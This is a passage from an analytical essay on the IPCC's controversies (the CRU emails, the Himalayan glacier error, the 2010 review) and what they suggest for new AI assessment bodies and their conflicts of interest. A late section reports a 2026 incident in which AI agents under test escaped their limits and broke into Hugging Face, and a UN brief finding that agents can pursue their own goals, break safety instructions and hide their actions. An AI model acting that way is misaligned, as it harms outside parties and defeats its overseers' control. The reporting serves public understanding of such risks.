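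CRU received only seven formal requests between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2009, then about 60 within five days that July. Most of the 60 asked about confidentiality agreements with particular countries. One applicant sent the template without filling it in, so the request still contained the instruction to insert "5 or so countries". Jones was therefore right that people were organising against him. But Russell and colleagues concluded that CRU had helped to create the conditions for the campaign by being unhelpful to the first few people who asked.

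The most serious messages date from May 2008. David Holland, a critic of the IPCC, had requested emails about the 2007 report's chapter on past climates, which Briffa had helped write. While revising the chapter, Briffa had confidentially sent reviewers' comments to an outside scientist, Eugene Wahl, and asked whether his text was fair. The IPCC's rules did not forbid this. On 9 May Jones forwarded Holland's request to Mann and others, adding, "We think we've found a way around this." On 29 May he asked Mann to delete any emails he had exchanged with Briffa about the report, and to get Wahl to do the same.

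Mann said in December 2009 that he had deleted nothing and that, to his knowledge, nobody had acted on the request. Scientific American's *Negating "Climategate"* adds that he had agreed at the time to contact Wahl.

Russell's team found "clear incitement" to delete emails, but no evidence of an attempt to delete anything that somebody had already requested. This second finding is hard to accept, because Jones had Holland's request at least 20 days before he wrote to Mann. Britain's Deputy Information Commissioner announced in January 2010 that the university had not handled Holland's requests as the law required, though his office had not completed an investigation. By then the six-month limit for prosecuting an offence had long passed, and no court ever considered the matter.

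### Five inquiries

| Inquiry | Reported | Set up by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons committee | March 2010 | Parliament | Data sharing, honesty, freedom of information |
| Oxburgh panel | April 2010 | University of East Anglia | CRU's published science |
| Russell review | July 2010 | University of East Anglia | The conduct of CRU's scientists |
| Pennsylvania State University | February and July 2010 | The university | Alleged misconduct by Mann |
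| US Environmental Protection Agency | July 2010 | The agency, after 10 petitions | Whether to reopen its finding on greenhouse gases |

The Commons committee held only one hearing because an election was near. It decided that the focus on Jones had been "largely misplaced", since climate scientists did not normally publish all their raw data and computer code, but it wanted them to start doing so. The chairman, Phil Willis, said this was because governments would spend trillions of pounds based on this research (UK Parliament, *Climate science 'must become more transparent'*, 2010). The committee placed much of the blame for the handling of information requests on the university.

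The committee's best argument was that other groups had produced temperature records similar to CRU's. Two American agencies, NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, had done so by their own methods from much the same station data. So had groups in Russia and Japan, and two more had used satellites. The committee reasoned that CRU's results would therefore be credible even if CRU had published neither its data nor its methods. One member, the Labour MP Graham Stringer, voted against this passage and against the statement that Jones's scientific reputation was intact. He lost both votes by three to one, with only four members voting.

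Lord Oxburgh, a British geologist, led a panel that read 11 of CRU's papers. The panel found no deliberate scientific malpractice but thought the researchers were slightly disorganised. It was surprised that they had not worked more closely with professional statisticians, given how heavily they depended on statistics.

Russell, a former head of the University of Glasgow, led the broadest inquiry into the scientists' conduct. His team did not doubt their "rigour and honesty" and found nothing that might undermine the IPCC's conclusions. But it found that both CRU and the University of East Anglia had consistently failed to be properly open.

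Pennsylvania State University cleared Mann in two stages. In February it dismissed allegations that he had falsified data, deleted emails or misused confidential information. In July, after a fuller investigation, it found that he had not departed from accepted research practice. It criticized him only for sharing colleagues' unpublished manuscripts without their express consent.

The American case had the most direct bearing on policy. On the day the Copenhagen conference opened, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which allowed it to regulate them. Opponents cited the emails in petitions asking it to reconsider. The agency refused all 10 petitions after several months of review (EPA 2010), and in its formal notice it called their arguments "inadequate and generally unscientific". It also pointed out that the papers the scientists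 had supposedly suppressed were in the IPCC's report, according to a summary in Grist (2010). The EPA was not a neutral judge of the scientists, because it was ruling on a challenge to its own decision. But its refusal shows that the emails did not change a government's decision on a matter with large economic consequences.

### Complaints about the inquiries

In *EPA Refuses to Reconsider Harmful Energy Regulations* (2010), the Competitive Enterprise Institute, one of the petitioners, accused the agency of leaving its scientific judgement to "the Climategate schemers at the IPCC". Montford argued in *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for Lawson's foundation, that all three British inquiries were hurried, that their terms of reference were unclear, and that too little care had gone into choosing balanced panels. He added that the Royal Society had let CRU suggest the papers that Oxburgh's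 panel would read.

Some of these complaints are fair. The university appointed the people who judged it. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, resigned from Russell's team on the day it was presented to the press, after critics found an interview in which he had already commented on the affair. Geoffrey Boulton, who stayed on, had worked at the university full-time until 1980 and part-time until 1986. The team held no public hearings, although the Commons committee had asked for them, and it interviewed few people from outside the university. It tried to examine the rest of the server but largely failed. UK Parliament's *Report published* (2011) records that a new Commons committee reviewed both of the university's inquiries.

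A better inquiry might have been harsher about the deleted emails, but it could hardly have overturned the temperature record, which did not depend on Jones's reputation. The British columnist George Monbiot, who accepts the science, had called for Jones to resign. After reading the evidence, he concluded in *Filth and Fury* (Monbiot 2010) that Jones should stay, "but only just".

### Al-Sabban in Copenhagen

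None of these inquiries had reported when delegates met in December 2009. Mohammad Al-Sabban, who had led the Saudi resistance in Madrid 14 years earlier, was now his country's chief climate negotiator. He told BBC News beforehand that the emails would have a "huge impact" on the talks, according to HuffPost's *Saudi Arabia's Surprising About-Face on Climate Change* (2012). He also said they appeared to show no relationship whatsoever between human activity and climate change.

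The Saudis were returning to an old position. According to a report carried by Montana Public Radio, they had stopped disputing the science a few years earlier and turned to delaying tactics and demands for $100 billion to $200 billion to make up for lost oil revenue. The emails made it easy for them to dispute the science again.

On the opening day, 7 December, Al-Sabban told the conference that trust in the science was "definitely shaken", just as governments were about to accept sacrifices based on it. He asked for an independent investigation and said the IPCC, as the accused party, could not conduct it. The National's *Copenhagen opens to controversy* also reports Pachauri's reply that the panel's report relied on measurements by many independent institutions and that 2,500 reviewers had gone over it.

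Pachauri was sharper with reporters the next morning. He said that oil and politics mixed well, but he was not sure "if oil and science mix well". Engelman, a member of a law school delegation, reports in the blog post *Oil and politics mix well* that Pachauri promised to look for "lessons learned" from the emails and dismissed the idea of a formal investigation. His remark about oil was an effective comment on Al-Sabban's motives, but it did not answer Al-Sabban's request. An organisation under suspicion is poorly placed to investigate itself, whatever the motives of the person who says so. By March 2010, after an error about Himalayan glaciers had also come to light, Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General had asked an outside body to review the IPCC.

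Other delegations carried on with the talks. The National reported that supporters of a treaty quickly dismissed the affair, and in Scientific American's view, most negotiators no longer had doubts about the science that the emails could revive. Engelman called the matter "far from the most pressing issue" compared with technology, land use and emission cuts. These accounts mention no other government joining Al-Sabban's call. Delegates had good reason to be calm, since their governments, including Saudi Arabia's, had approved the summaries of the 2007 report.

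### Whether the emails changed the result

The Copenhagen conference ended without a treaty, as Al-Sabban had predicted. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on the Copenhagen Accord, a short text with no binding limits on emissions. Several governments, including those of Venezuela, Bolivia and Sudan, objected to it, so the conference could only "take note" of it.

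The causes he gave did not originate with the emails. President Obama had offered to cut American emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020, but the Senate had not passed the necessary law. Rich and developing countries disagreed about whether to extend the Kyoto Protocol or replace it with an agreement that would bind both. China resisted outside checks on its emissions, and poorer countries resented texts that a few governments had drafted without them. The dispute over those texts arose during the conference and had nothing to do with CRU, and the other disputes were older than the emails.

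The accord's wording is even better evidence. It recognises "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. The big emitters could easily have dropped that phrase if the emails had weakened the IPCC's standing with them.

HuffPost's contributor concludes that the failure had "absolutely nothing to do with the science". That may be slightly too strong, because the emails could have contributed indirectly, through the US Senate. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma and other opponents of climate legislation emphasized them, and the Senate never passed the bill. But the bill was in trouble before November, and in June 2010, with the affair still in the news, the Senate voted down a resolution to overturn the Environmental Protection Agency's finding. The emails may have made the bill slightly harder to pass, but a larger effect would be difficult to show.

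### What the public made of it

Russell's team believed that the emails had reduced confidence in climate science around the world, but offered no measurements. Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale University and colleagues measured American opinion through nationally representative surveys of adults. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in January 2010, and the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell from 83% to 74%.

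The team's 2013 paper, *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, attributed part of the decline to the emails. Trust fell mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Surveys taken more than a year apart cannot easily separate the effect of the emails from other causes. In that time the United States also had a deep recession, a new president and less news coverage of climate change, which the paper discusses as rival explanations. Even after the decline, Americans trusted scientists more than any other source on climate change.

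In a 2014 study, William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google searches to measure how long people paid attention to the affair. They found that related searches declined with a half-life of about six days. General interest in climate change had already been declining since 2007. However, searches measure curiosity rather than belief, and some people who looked up the emails only once in November 2009 may have lost trust for years.

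### Why private messages are so useful to an opponent

In both the surveys and the conference hall, the emails mostly influenced people who already leaned against climate policy. Al-Sabban needed only a few words that newspapers had already printed, rather than an error in the temperature record, which his officials had failed to find in Madrid. Jones's side then had to explain wood density, divergence and a caption from 1999, and few people would listen to such a long explanation.

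Readers also tend to treat what people say in private as their real view, because people are franker when they think nobody else is listening. CRU had discussed divergence in paper after paper, yet readers took a hurried email as the truth about it. Russell and colleagues cite social psychology research that suggests caution, because people write more extremely in email than in letters or conversation, often about ordinary matters. Frank messages can also reflect well on a scientist. In a little-known email from the same file, sent in February 2006, Briffa urged a co-author not to "over egg the pudding", and not to let senior colleagues push their chapter "beyond where we know is right".

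### The messages of AI researchers

Some private emails about AI are already public. In 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he had helped to found, and the company responded by publishing emails from its early years. In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever had written that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. More emails later became public as court exhibits. All these emails concerned a company and its founders, and no government is known to have used them in a negotiation, so they are at most a partial parallel to the CRU affair.

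People who work on AI can have their messages exposed in different ways, depending on their employer. An AI researcher at a public university may face the same kind of information request as Jones did. So may the British officials who staff the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, since the Freedom of Information Act covers their department. The public cannot request messages that an AI company's employees write on its systems, but a court can order the company to produce them, and the company can publish whichever ones suit it. When a scientist leaves the company to join an international panel, it still holds years of their correspondence.

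A leaked doubt about a finding would probably do less harm in AI than it did in climate science. The International AI Safety Report has already told governments that experts disagree about the gravest risks, so delegates would not be shocked to learn that one of its contributors was unsure. A leaked message about leaving something out of the report to please a government or a company would be much worse. A careless remark about how somebody got a seat on the UN AI panel would give the United States evidence for its complaint about how the members were selected.

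AI scientists would also find it harder to use CRU's best defence, which was that other groups could take the same weather records and get the same curve. Much of the evidence about advanced AI comes from tests on models that only their developers can fully examine, so an outsider who distrusts the tester can't always repeat the test. An AI panel could still keep and publish reviewers' comments and its own replies, the kind of record that helped Jones. It could also decide in advance who outside the panel would investigate a charge against its members. Pachauri had no outside investigator to name when Al-Sabban asked for one.

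## The glacier error, the charges against Pachauri and the 2010 review

The 2009 emails came from a university, so the IPCC could answer that its own reports were sound. It lost that defence about two months later, in January 2010, when it had to disown a prediction in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. By then a newspaper had also accused its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, of profiting from his outside posts.

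### A paragraph about the Himalayas

The passage was in the Asia chapter of the Working Group II report, on the impacts of climate change. According to the passage, the likelihood of the glaciers disappearing by 2035, "and perhaps sooner", was very high if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. According to the next sentence, their area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. This contradicted the first claim, because the glaciers would still cover an area about the size of Iceland.

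The IPCC cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. WWF had repeated the date, which came from Syed Hasnain, an Indian glaciologist quoted in the magazine *New Scientist*. By 2010 Hasnain was a senior fellow at The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI) in New Delhi, according to Business Standard's *IPCC admits 'Himalayan' blunder*. Pachauri ran that institute. Neither the magazine article nor the WWF report was peer-reviewed.

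Several people objected to the glacier paragraph before publication. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), the outside review of the IPCC, traced the paragraph through the panel's archive of comments and replies. Six experts read the section in the first draft and did not criticise it. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben Gurion University wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors admitted in their note that they had missed this one. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim applied to the large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the west, and named papers suggesting that these were expanding. The authors replied that they could not get hold of the papers and would consider them for the final version, but they did not change the text. A member of the working group's support staff pointed out that the section had only one reference.

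India's government, commenting on the draft Summary for Policymakers, called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked the authors to support it with a reference or delete it. They removed the regional boxes from the summary and shortened the rest. The date did not appear in the final summary, as the Deccan Herald reported, but it stayed in the chapter.

The Asia chapter drew 1,553 of the assessment's roughly 90,000 comments, and its hurried authors understandably missed two good ones. Review editors were supposed to prevent this, and the council blamed them as well as the authors. Governments only accept the chapters, so no delegation had approved the date, which probably limited the harm among governments.

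### Pachauri's answer

In the autumn of 2009 India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, called the panel's conclusions about the glaciers alarmist. Pachauri accused him of relying on "voodoo science", called him extremely arrogant and objected that his claims were not peer-reviewed. The 2035 date did not come from peer-reviewed work either. India had first nominated Pachauri as chair, and its officials had queried the date in writing. Insulting a minister can lose a chair more support in the plenary than insulting a columnist, because ministers send delegations there.

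On 20 January, the panel's leaders issued a statement (IPCC, 2010) that opens by quoting a different passage on glaciers and water supply, which they called "robust". They then conceded that one paragraph in a 938-page report contained "poorly substantiated estimates", and regretted that its writers had applied the IPCC's procedures poorly. The statement does not give the year 2035, use the word "error" or promise a correction. Reporters, including Raloff in *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error*, described the mistake more plainly.

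According to the council, the statement came more than a month after the mistake was widely known. The IPCC's leaders explained that their communications post had been vacant and that they had lost contact with the working groups for the 2007 report, which had disbanded. The second problem was harder to fix than the vacancy, because nobody was clearly responsible for a report after its working groups disbanded. Murari Lal, who helped write the section, had meanwhile defended the use of the date and said that any error was Hasnain's.

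### The charges about money

In December 2009 the *Sunday Telegraph*, a British newspaper, suggested that Pachauri had made a fortune from his links with companies that stood to gain from climate policy. TERI had the accounting firm KPMG examine his finances. KPMG found no evidence that he had benefited personally from his advisory posts, because the companies had paid their fees to TERI. In August 2010 the newspaper apologised and accepted KPMG's finding that he had not made "millions of dollars".

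Pachauri had not enriched himself, but that did not settle whether a chair of the IPCC should hold such posts at all. The InterAcademy Council noted that people had questioned his work as an adviser to energy companies and a member of their boards. It did not investigate, because its task was to review the panel's procedures. But the council's definition of a conflict of interest includes an unfair advantage for "any person or organization", so fees paid to his institute, TERI, would still have needed an explanation. TERI had also chosen the accountants, which weakened his defence.

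Pachauri could not point to a rule he had followed, because the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its chair, co-chairs or authors. Only the secretariat's staff were covered, through their employers, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. This was common at the time. Two other large assessments, on ecosystems and on biodiversity, had no such policy, and the UN's ozone panels had a code of conduct but no disclosure forms. But the IPCC pays its chair nothing, and every chair so far had kept substantial professional duties elsewhere, so a chair was almost certain to have outside ties. Under a policy, Pachauri could have produced a disclosure form filed before anybody accused him and someone else's decision that his posts were acceptable. Instead, he had to prove his innocence after many readers had already made up their minds.

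### The InterAcademy Council's review

UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and Pachauri jointly requested the review in March 2010. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, appointed twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. Over about four months, they met three times, sent out a public questionnaire and took evidence from more than 400 people. They heard from Pachauri and his predecessor, Robert Watson, but also from John Christy, whom ExxonMobil's lobbyist had recommended to the White House in 2001. Another twelve experts checked the draft.

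The review was independent of Pachauri, though not entirely of the IPCC's sponsors. The UN Environment Programme signed the $950,000 contract, and seven governments and the World Meteorological Organization contributed money. Brian Hoskins, one of the experts who checked the draft, had been a review editor for the IPCC's 2007 report. The review, published on 30 August, was still fairly blunt. Shapiro's committee judged the assessment process successful overall, but found that the panel's management had hardly changed in two decades while its task had grown enormously.

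The committee complained that the plenary made the major decisions only once a year and that the Bureau met too seldom to manage the panel in between. It recommended an Executive Committee of no more than twelve people that could act between sessions, for example by approving minor corrections. Three members should be independent, including some from outside climate science. The committee also wanted governments to elect a senior scientist as Executive Director to run the secretariat and speak for the panel.

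The committee thought that twelve years, or two terms, was too long for anyone to chair a panel in such a contested field, and proposed a limit of one assessment. Pachauri was already in his second term, which that limit would have ruled out, but the committee did not ask him to leave.

The committee proposed that review editors summarise the most serious objections to each draft chapter. Authors would have to answer those in detail and could deal briefly with the rest. The committee also noticed a deeper weakness in the process, since the co-chairs responsible for a report also choose its review editors. It suggested ways to separate the two roles but made no formal recommendation, because it could not name a scientific body with the capacity and recognised legitimacy to take over such a large task.

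Its criticism of how the panel expressed *uncertainty* was more technical. In the 2007 report each working group had used a different scale:

- Working Group I mostly gave the likelihood of an event, so that "extremely likely" meant a probability above 95%.
- Working Group II mostly gave its confidence in a statement, so that "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right.
- Working Group III gave no numbers, and described how much evidence there was and how far experts agreed.

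The committee found that Working Group II had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence and in others that were too vague to refute. It wanted all three groups to describe the evidence and the level of agreement, and to give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence. The glacier paragraph had assigned a very high likelihood to a date that nobody had calculated. The committee also wanted authors to print numerical probabilities beside phrases like "very likely", because readers interpret such phrases differently.

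The committee also asked for a communications strategy, with guidelines on who could speak for the IPCC, and for a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy. The policy should distinguish a strong opinion, which a colleague with a different opinion can balance, from an interest that a report's outcome could directly affect.

### What governments adopted and declined

Governments began considering the report in Busan in October 2010 and finished in Geneva in June 2012. IPCC (2012), the press release that closed the process, says that most of the recommendations were adopted. That is true, but governments weakened several of them first.

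| Recommendation | Decision |
|---|---|
| Executive Committee with three independent members | Created in 2011, without the independent members |
| Elected Executive Director | Declined |
| One term for the chair and co-chairs | Adopted from the next term, with exceptions possible |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted in May 2011, with procedures and a disclosure form in November |
| Stronger review editors | Guidance at first, with formal rules left for later |
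| Stricter rules on sources without peer review, and labels for them | New rules, but no labels |
| Common approach to uncertainty | Adopted as guidance |
| Written government comments before approval sessions | Treated as existing practice |
| Communications strategy | Adopted in June 2012 |

Governments readily adopted rules for authors but were much more reluctant to bring new people into the leadership. All the full members of the Executive Committee already held elected posts in the IPCC. When the IPCC considered the post of Executive Director, it decided that the head of the secretariat should remain an appointee, "in keeping with UN practice". The term limit did not apply to Pachauri. Governments also kept the right to raise new objections from the floor during an approval session, although they strengthened the authors' position slightly. Under the old rules, a chapter's lead authors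 "may be asked" to help keep a summary consistent with the report, while under the new rules governments should consult them.

The new rules on sources, which the IPCC adopted in May 2011, exclude blogs and broadcasts and treat newspapers and magazines as generally invalid. The rule against magazines would have kept out the *New Scientist* interview, but it would not have stopped the 2035 date, which reached the IPCC through WWF. A report from an organisation like WWF remains acceptable if IPCC authors check its quality, as the old rules also required. Much still depends on whether an author looks up where a number came from.

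A complete ban on sources that weren't peer-reviewed would have done more damage. In the 2001 assessment, peer-reviewed articles made up 84% of the references in Working Group I's report but only 36% in that of Working Group III, which relies heavily on company and government reports. Pearce and Mahony warn that even the tighter guidelines may shut out knowledge from places that few accredited scientists have studied. These places are often in poor countries, whose governments already complain of being overlooked.

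The *error protocol* was the most direct response to the glacier affair. According to IPCC (2010), the Bureau began discussing it in May 2010, before the review reported. Anybody can now report a suspected error to the address on the IPCC's *Errata* page. The secretariat logs the claim and passes it to the current leaders of the relevant working group, who decide with their bureau whether to act, which fills the gap left by the disbanded groups. If the original authors agree that they made a mistake, it is corrected. If they disagree, a small review group examines the text, followed by a committee of at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. If the two sides still can't agree, the chair signs a "contested erratum" to inform readers of the dispute.

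IPCC (2013), the amended version, limits the procedure to mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, so critics can't use it to reopen a judgement or add newer research. Its weakness is that it can be slow. Each of the two review bodies may take two months to appoint and two more to report, so a disputed claim could go unresolved for eight months, when a delay of one month had looked like evasion in 2010.

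The conflict-of-interest policy had a difficult start. In the month governments adopted it, the panel released the summary of a special report on renewable energy. The press release highlighted one optimistic scenario, which critics traced to a Greenpeace study. Carbon Brief's *IPCC SRREN report reveals legitimate issues with the organisation's communications* (2011) explains that the study's lead author, Sven Teske of Greenpeace, was also a lead author on the IPCC report. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, rejected the charge of bias as unfounded and defended the summary as balanced in *Different views ensure IPCC balance*. His reply is fair on the question of bias but less convincing about Teske, because the council had specifically asked the panel to consider whether authors would be assessing their own work or their employer's.

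Pielke (2011), an American political scientist and critic of the panel, pointed out that the policy was not yet in force. Pachauri had told *The Economist* that it would not be fair to impose it on authors the panel had already selected for its next report. But governments had decided in May to work towards early implementation, and in November they adopted the procedures and the form. IISD (2011) reported that delegates at the November session were also frustrated by slow progress on the communications strategy.

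The policy has lasted, and the version in IPCC (2024) covers the chair, the rest of the Bureau, the main authors, the review editors and the professional staff of the support units. Governments have been less diligent about reviewing their rules as a whole. The panel is supposed to review its principles at least every five years (IPCC, 2026), but in March 2026 delegates in Bangkok postponed the review to later sessions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* (2026).

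### How far standing had fallen

Admirers of the IPCC credit these reforms with restoring its authority. The council cites polls that showed public confidence in climate science falling in Britain and the United States, and blames part of the fall on the IPCC's poor communications.

Governments, by contrast, did not reduce the IPCC's role in any of their 2010–2012 decisions, and those that paid for the review evidently wanted to keep the panel. They left Pachauri in office and exempted him from the new limit on terms. They also rejected the independent members whom the council had recommended to make the panel more credible. If delegations had stopped believing the IPCC, they would probably not have left the same kind of people in charge.

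The reforms also probably came too late to rescue the panel's standing with governments. Governments adopted the last of them in June 2012, and the panel had kept its place in the negotiations throughout. Neither the council nor the Dutch environmental assessment agency, which had examined the regional findings of the 2007 report, had overturned the report's main conclusions. The panel's standing had therefore probably not fallen far, except possibly in India, where distrust of the panel predated the glacier error and Ramesh turned out to be right.

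The reforms still had some use. They gave the next chair an answer to questions that Pachauri could only take personally. An official defending an IPCC finding at home can now also refer doubters to a published procedure instead of vouching for the authors.

### What the AI assessments have written down

The two AI bodies could draw on some of these lessons from the start. Members of the UN AI panel have always had a duty of disclosure, which the IPCC lacked for its first 23 years. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel describes this duty as covering financial, professional and personal interests. Panel members also serve three-year terms, which are shorter than a single IPCC assessment.

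The panel's FAQ contains no procedure for correcting a report and no equivalent of the review editor who checks that authors have answered their critics. The panel's rules of procedure could still include both. Meanwhile, the panel could publish a correction in one of the short thematic briefs it may issue, or announce it in a briefing to the General Assembly.

Under the British government's notice on the International AI Safety Report, the writers make the final decision on comments, as IPCC authors do, though a review editor oversees the IPCC authors. Yoshua Bengio's tenure as chair depends on his sponsor, not on a term limit like the IPCC's.

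Both bodies publish about once a year, so a mistake may stand for less time than one in an IPCC assessment. But a new edition is a poor substitute for an error protocol. It can drop a false statement without readers noticing, and without a protocol, a government that spots a mistake has no designated contact to report it to. The IPCC's protocol also distinguishes mistakes from findings that later research has overtaken. AI assessors need that distinction more than the IPCC does, because so many of their findings will soon be out of date.

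A government was one of the reviewers who asked for evidence about the Himalayan glaciers. The UN panel on AI does not submit its findings to governments for approval, so it will have to find equally sceptical reviewers itself.

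## Commercial and funding ties of AI scientists

Many of the people best able to check the UN AI panel's work are employees of the companies it assesses or have taken research money from them. Climate scientists seldom had this problem. Fossil fuel companies mostly fought the IPCC from outside, through lobbyists such as the sender of the 2001 ExxonMobil memo and groups such as the Global Climate Coalition. A few oil company scientists have written for the IPCC, but climate science never depended on oil companies for staff or measurements.

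AI companies employ many leading researchers, fund others and own the systems that assessors most want to examine. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, up from about 60% in 2023, although universities still led in highly cited papers. Oweke argues that industry money skews research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. The UN panel is supposed to help fill the resulting gap in research on those effects.

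### Company employees on the panel

Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, as Oweke pointed out in June 2026. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. None of the 40 works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

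Seven other members have founded or help to run a business that sells or uses AI. They include Román Orús, who co-founded the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing; Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud; and Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank, to whom Ukraine objected. Including founders and other executives raises the share of members with a commercial tie to more than a quarter, from 10% when only the big American employers are counted.

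The body that proposed the panel was closer to the leading laboratories. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In July 2026 Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, was convening an AI commission co-chaired by Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, with the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic among its members. The commission is separate from the panel, but the union provides some of the panel's secretariat, and Benioff is Savarese's boss.

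Members serve in a personal capacity, so Barral does not speak for Google, but this does not protect her job if she signs a finding that Google dislikes. This is a practical worry because critics, Oweke notes, have accused some of the four companies of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

### Evidence that companies control

The IPCC and the UN's AI panel both assess existing research and do none of their own. Much of the IPCC's evidence comes from weather services, universities and public space agencies. AI developers hold training data, unreleased models and records of internal tests, and the UN's AI panel has no regulatory power to demand them.

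The panel warned in its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. A week later Tucker and colleagues, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, pointed out that the panel had still relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Their examples were benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. They wanted the panel to explain how it corrected for the source of these numbers, but did not say the numbers were wrong.

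The flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* gives a more specific example. It says the panel took its claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model from two Anthropic pages and an article by Mozilla, a participant in Glasswing, Anthropic's project for finding software flaws. The blogger goes too far in calling this marketing, since a company can describe its own model accurately and outsiders may have had little else to cite. But three sources with a stake in the claims cannot corroborate one another, and the panel should at least have told readers that nobody independent had run the test.

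In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got past the limits of their test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The panel wrote its first thematic brief about the incident. It concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026).

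This breach had a victim outside OpenAI and became widely known. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, the panel might have heard about the incident only if OpenAI chose to publish it. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked ministers what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

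### The panel's donors

Tucker and colleagues were more concerned about money. The panel's preliminary report lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy built on the fortune of eBay's founder. It gives no amounts or conditions, does not separate cash from in-kind support, and includes no declarations of members' interests. The Umeå researchers stressed that this is not evidence of capture. They still found it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth were paying for a panel that warns about the concentration of AI power in a few rich countries and firms.

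The IPCC also relies on voluntary contributions, but the amount the United States gave is public. The UN panel could easily publish the same information about its own funding. Tucker and colleagues also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular report. They propose a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which the UN's office for digital technologies coordinates.

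The UN responds in its FAQ on the panel that members must disclose their interests, that the secretariat does not direct the science, and that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. Kahl (2026) reports in *One Expert, Many Seats*, a commentary on Bengio's appointments, that officials also assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where necessary. The UN and its critics can both be right, because the UN has collected the declarations but outsiders cannot see them.

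Other scientific bodies disclose more about their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee to assess them. Tucker and colleagues favour publishing each member's declaration for the AI panel. They disclosed their own ties at the end of their article, including Virginia Dignum's service on the advisory body that proposed the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, added that it had also received funding from the Omidyar Network.

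### What the UN acknowledged

On 25 September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times published Ahmed's investigation of the panel. Ahmed's central charge was that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline said the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, with only that word in quotation marks.

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias someone's judgement or appear to, so a person can have one and still judge fairly. An organisation that collects declarations of interest and agrees recusals has already accepted that some of its experts have conflicts. It can acknowledge this without conceding that a donor influenced a finding or that any member should leave.

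The panel had published its brief on the Hugging Face breach four days earlier. A body trying to please OpenAI's backers would have been unlikely to choose that subject, or to conclude that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". But donors who fear an AI catastrophe would have welcomed the brief, so it is much weaker evidence against the suspicion that the panel's outlook suits them.

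The same funder can support both AI developers and research on catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large American funder of such research, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving now helps fund LawZero, where Bengio is co-president.

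### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, in June 2025. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks* that its backers include the Gates Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. LawZero is trying to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that makes honest predictions about the world but has no goals and takes no actions. He hopes it could speed up research and serve as a check on more autonomous systems. Most large laboratories are instead building agents, which pursue objectives on a user's behalf.

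Bengio told Goldman that this work had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", and that he was very confident developers could build AI without hidden goals. He acknowledged that few researchers who worry about catastrophic risk share this view. LawZero has a board to help it decide whom to work with and how to share its results. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board, and Bengio is a member.

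LawZero gives Bengio a professional interest in one of the subjects he assesses. In the statement accompanying the September brief, he said the Hugging Face breach raised serious questions about how companies train AI agents. He may well be right, and 39 other experts had a say in the brief. But LawZero's case for funding rests on the same criticism, so an opponent could quote the two side by side.

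Bengio has described this sort of bias, which psychologists call motivated cognition. He told Goldman that people at AI companies shut out thoughts that threaten their self-image, and that he had done the same in his earlier research. Founders of safety organisations are presumably subject to the same bias.

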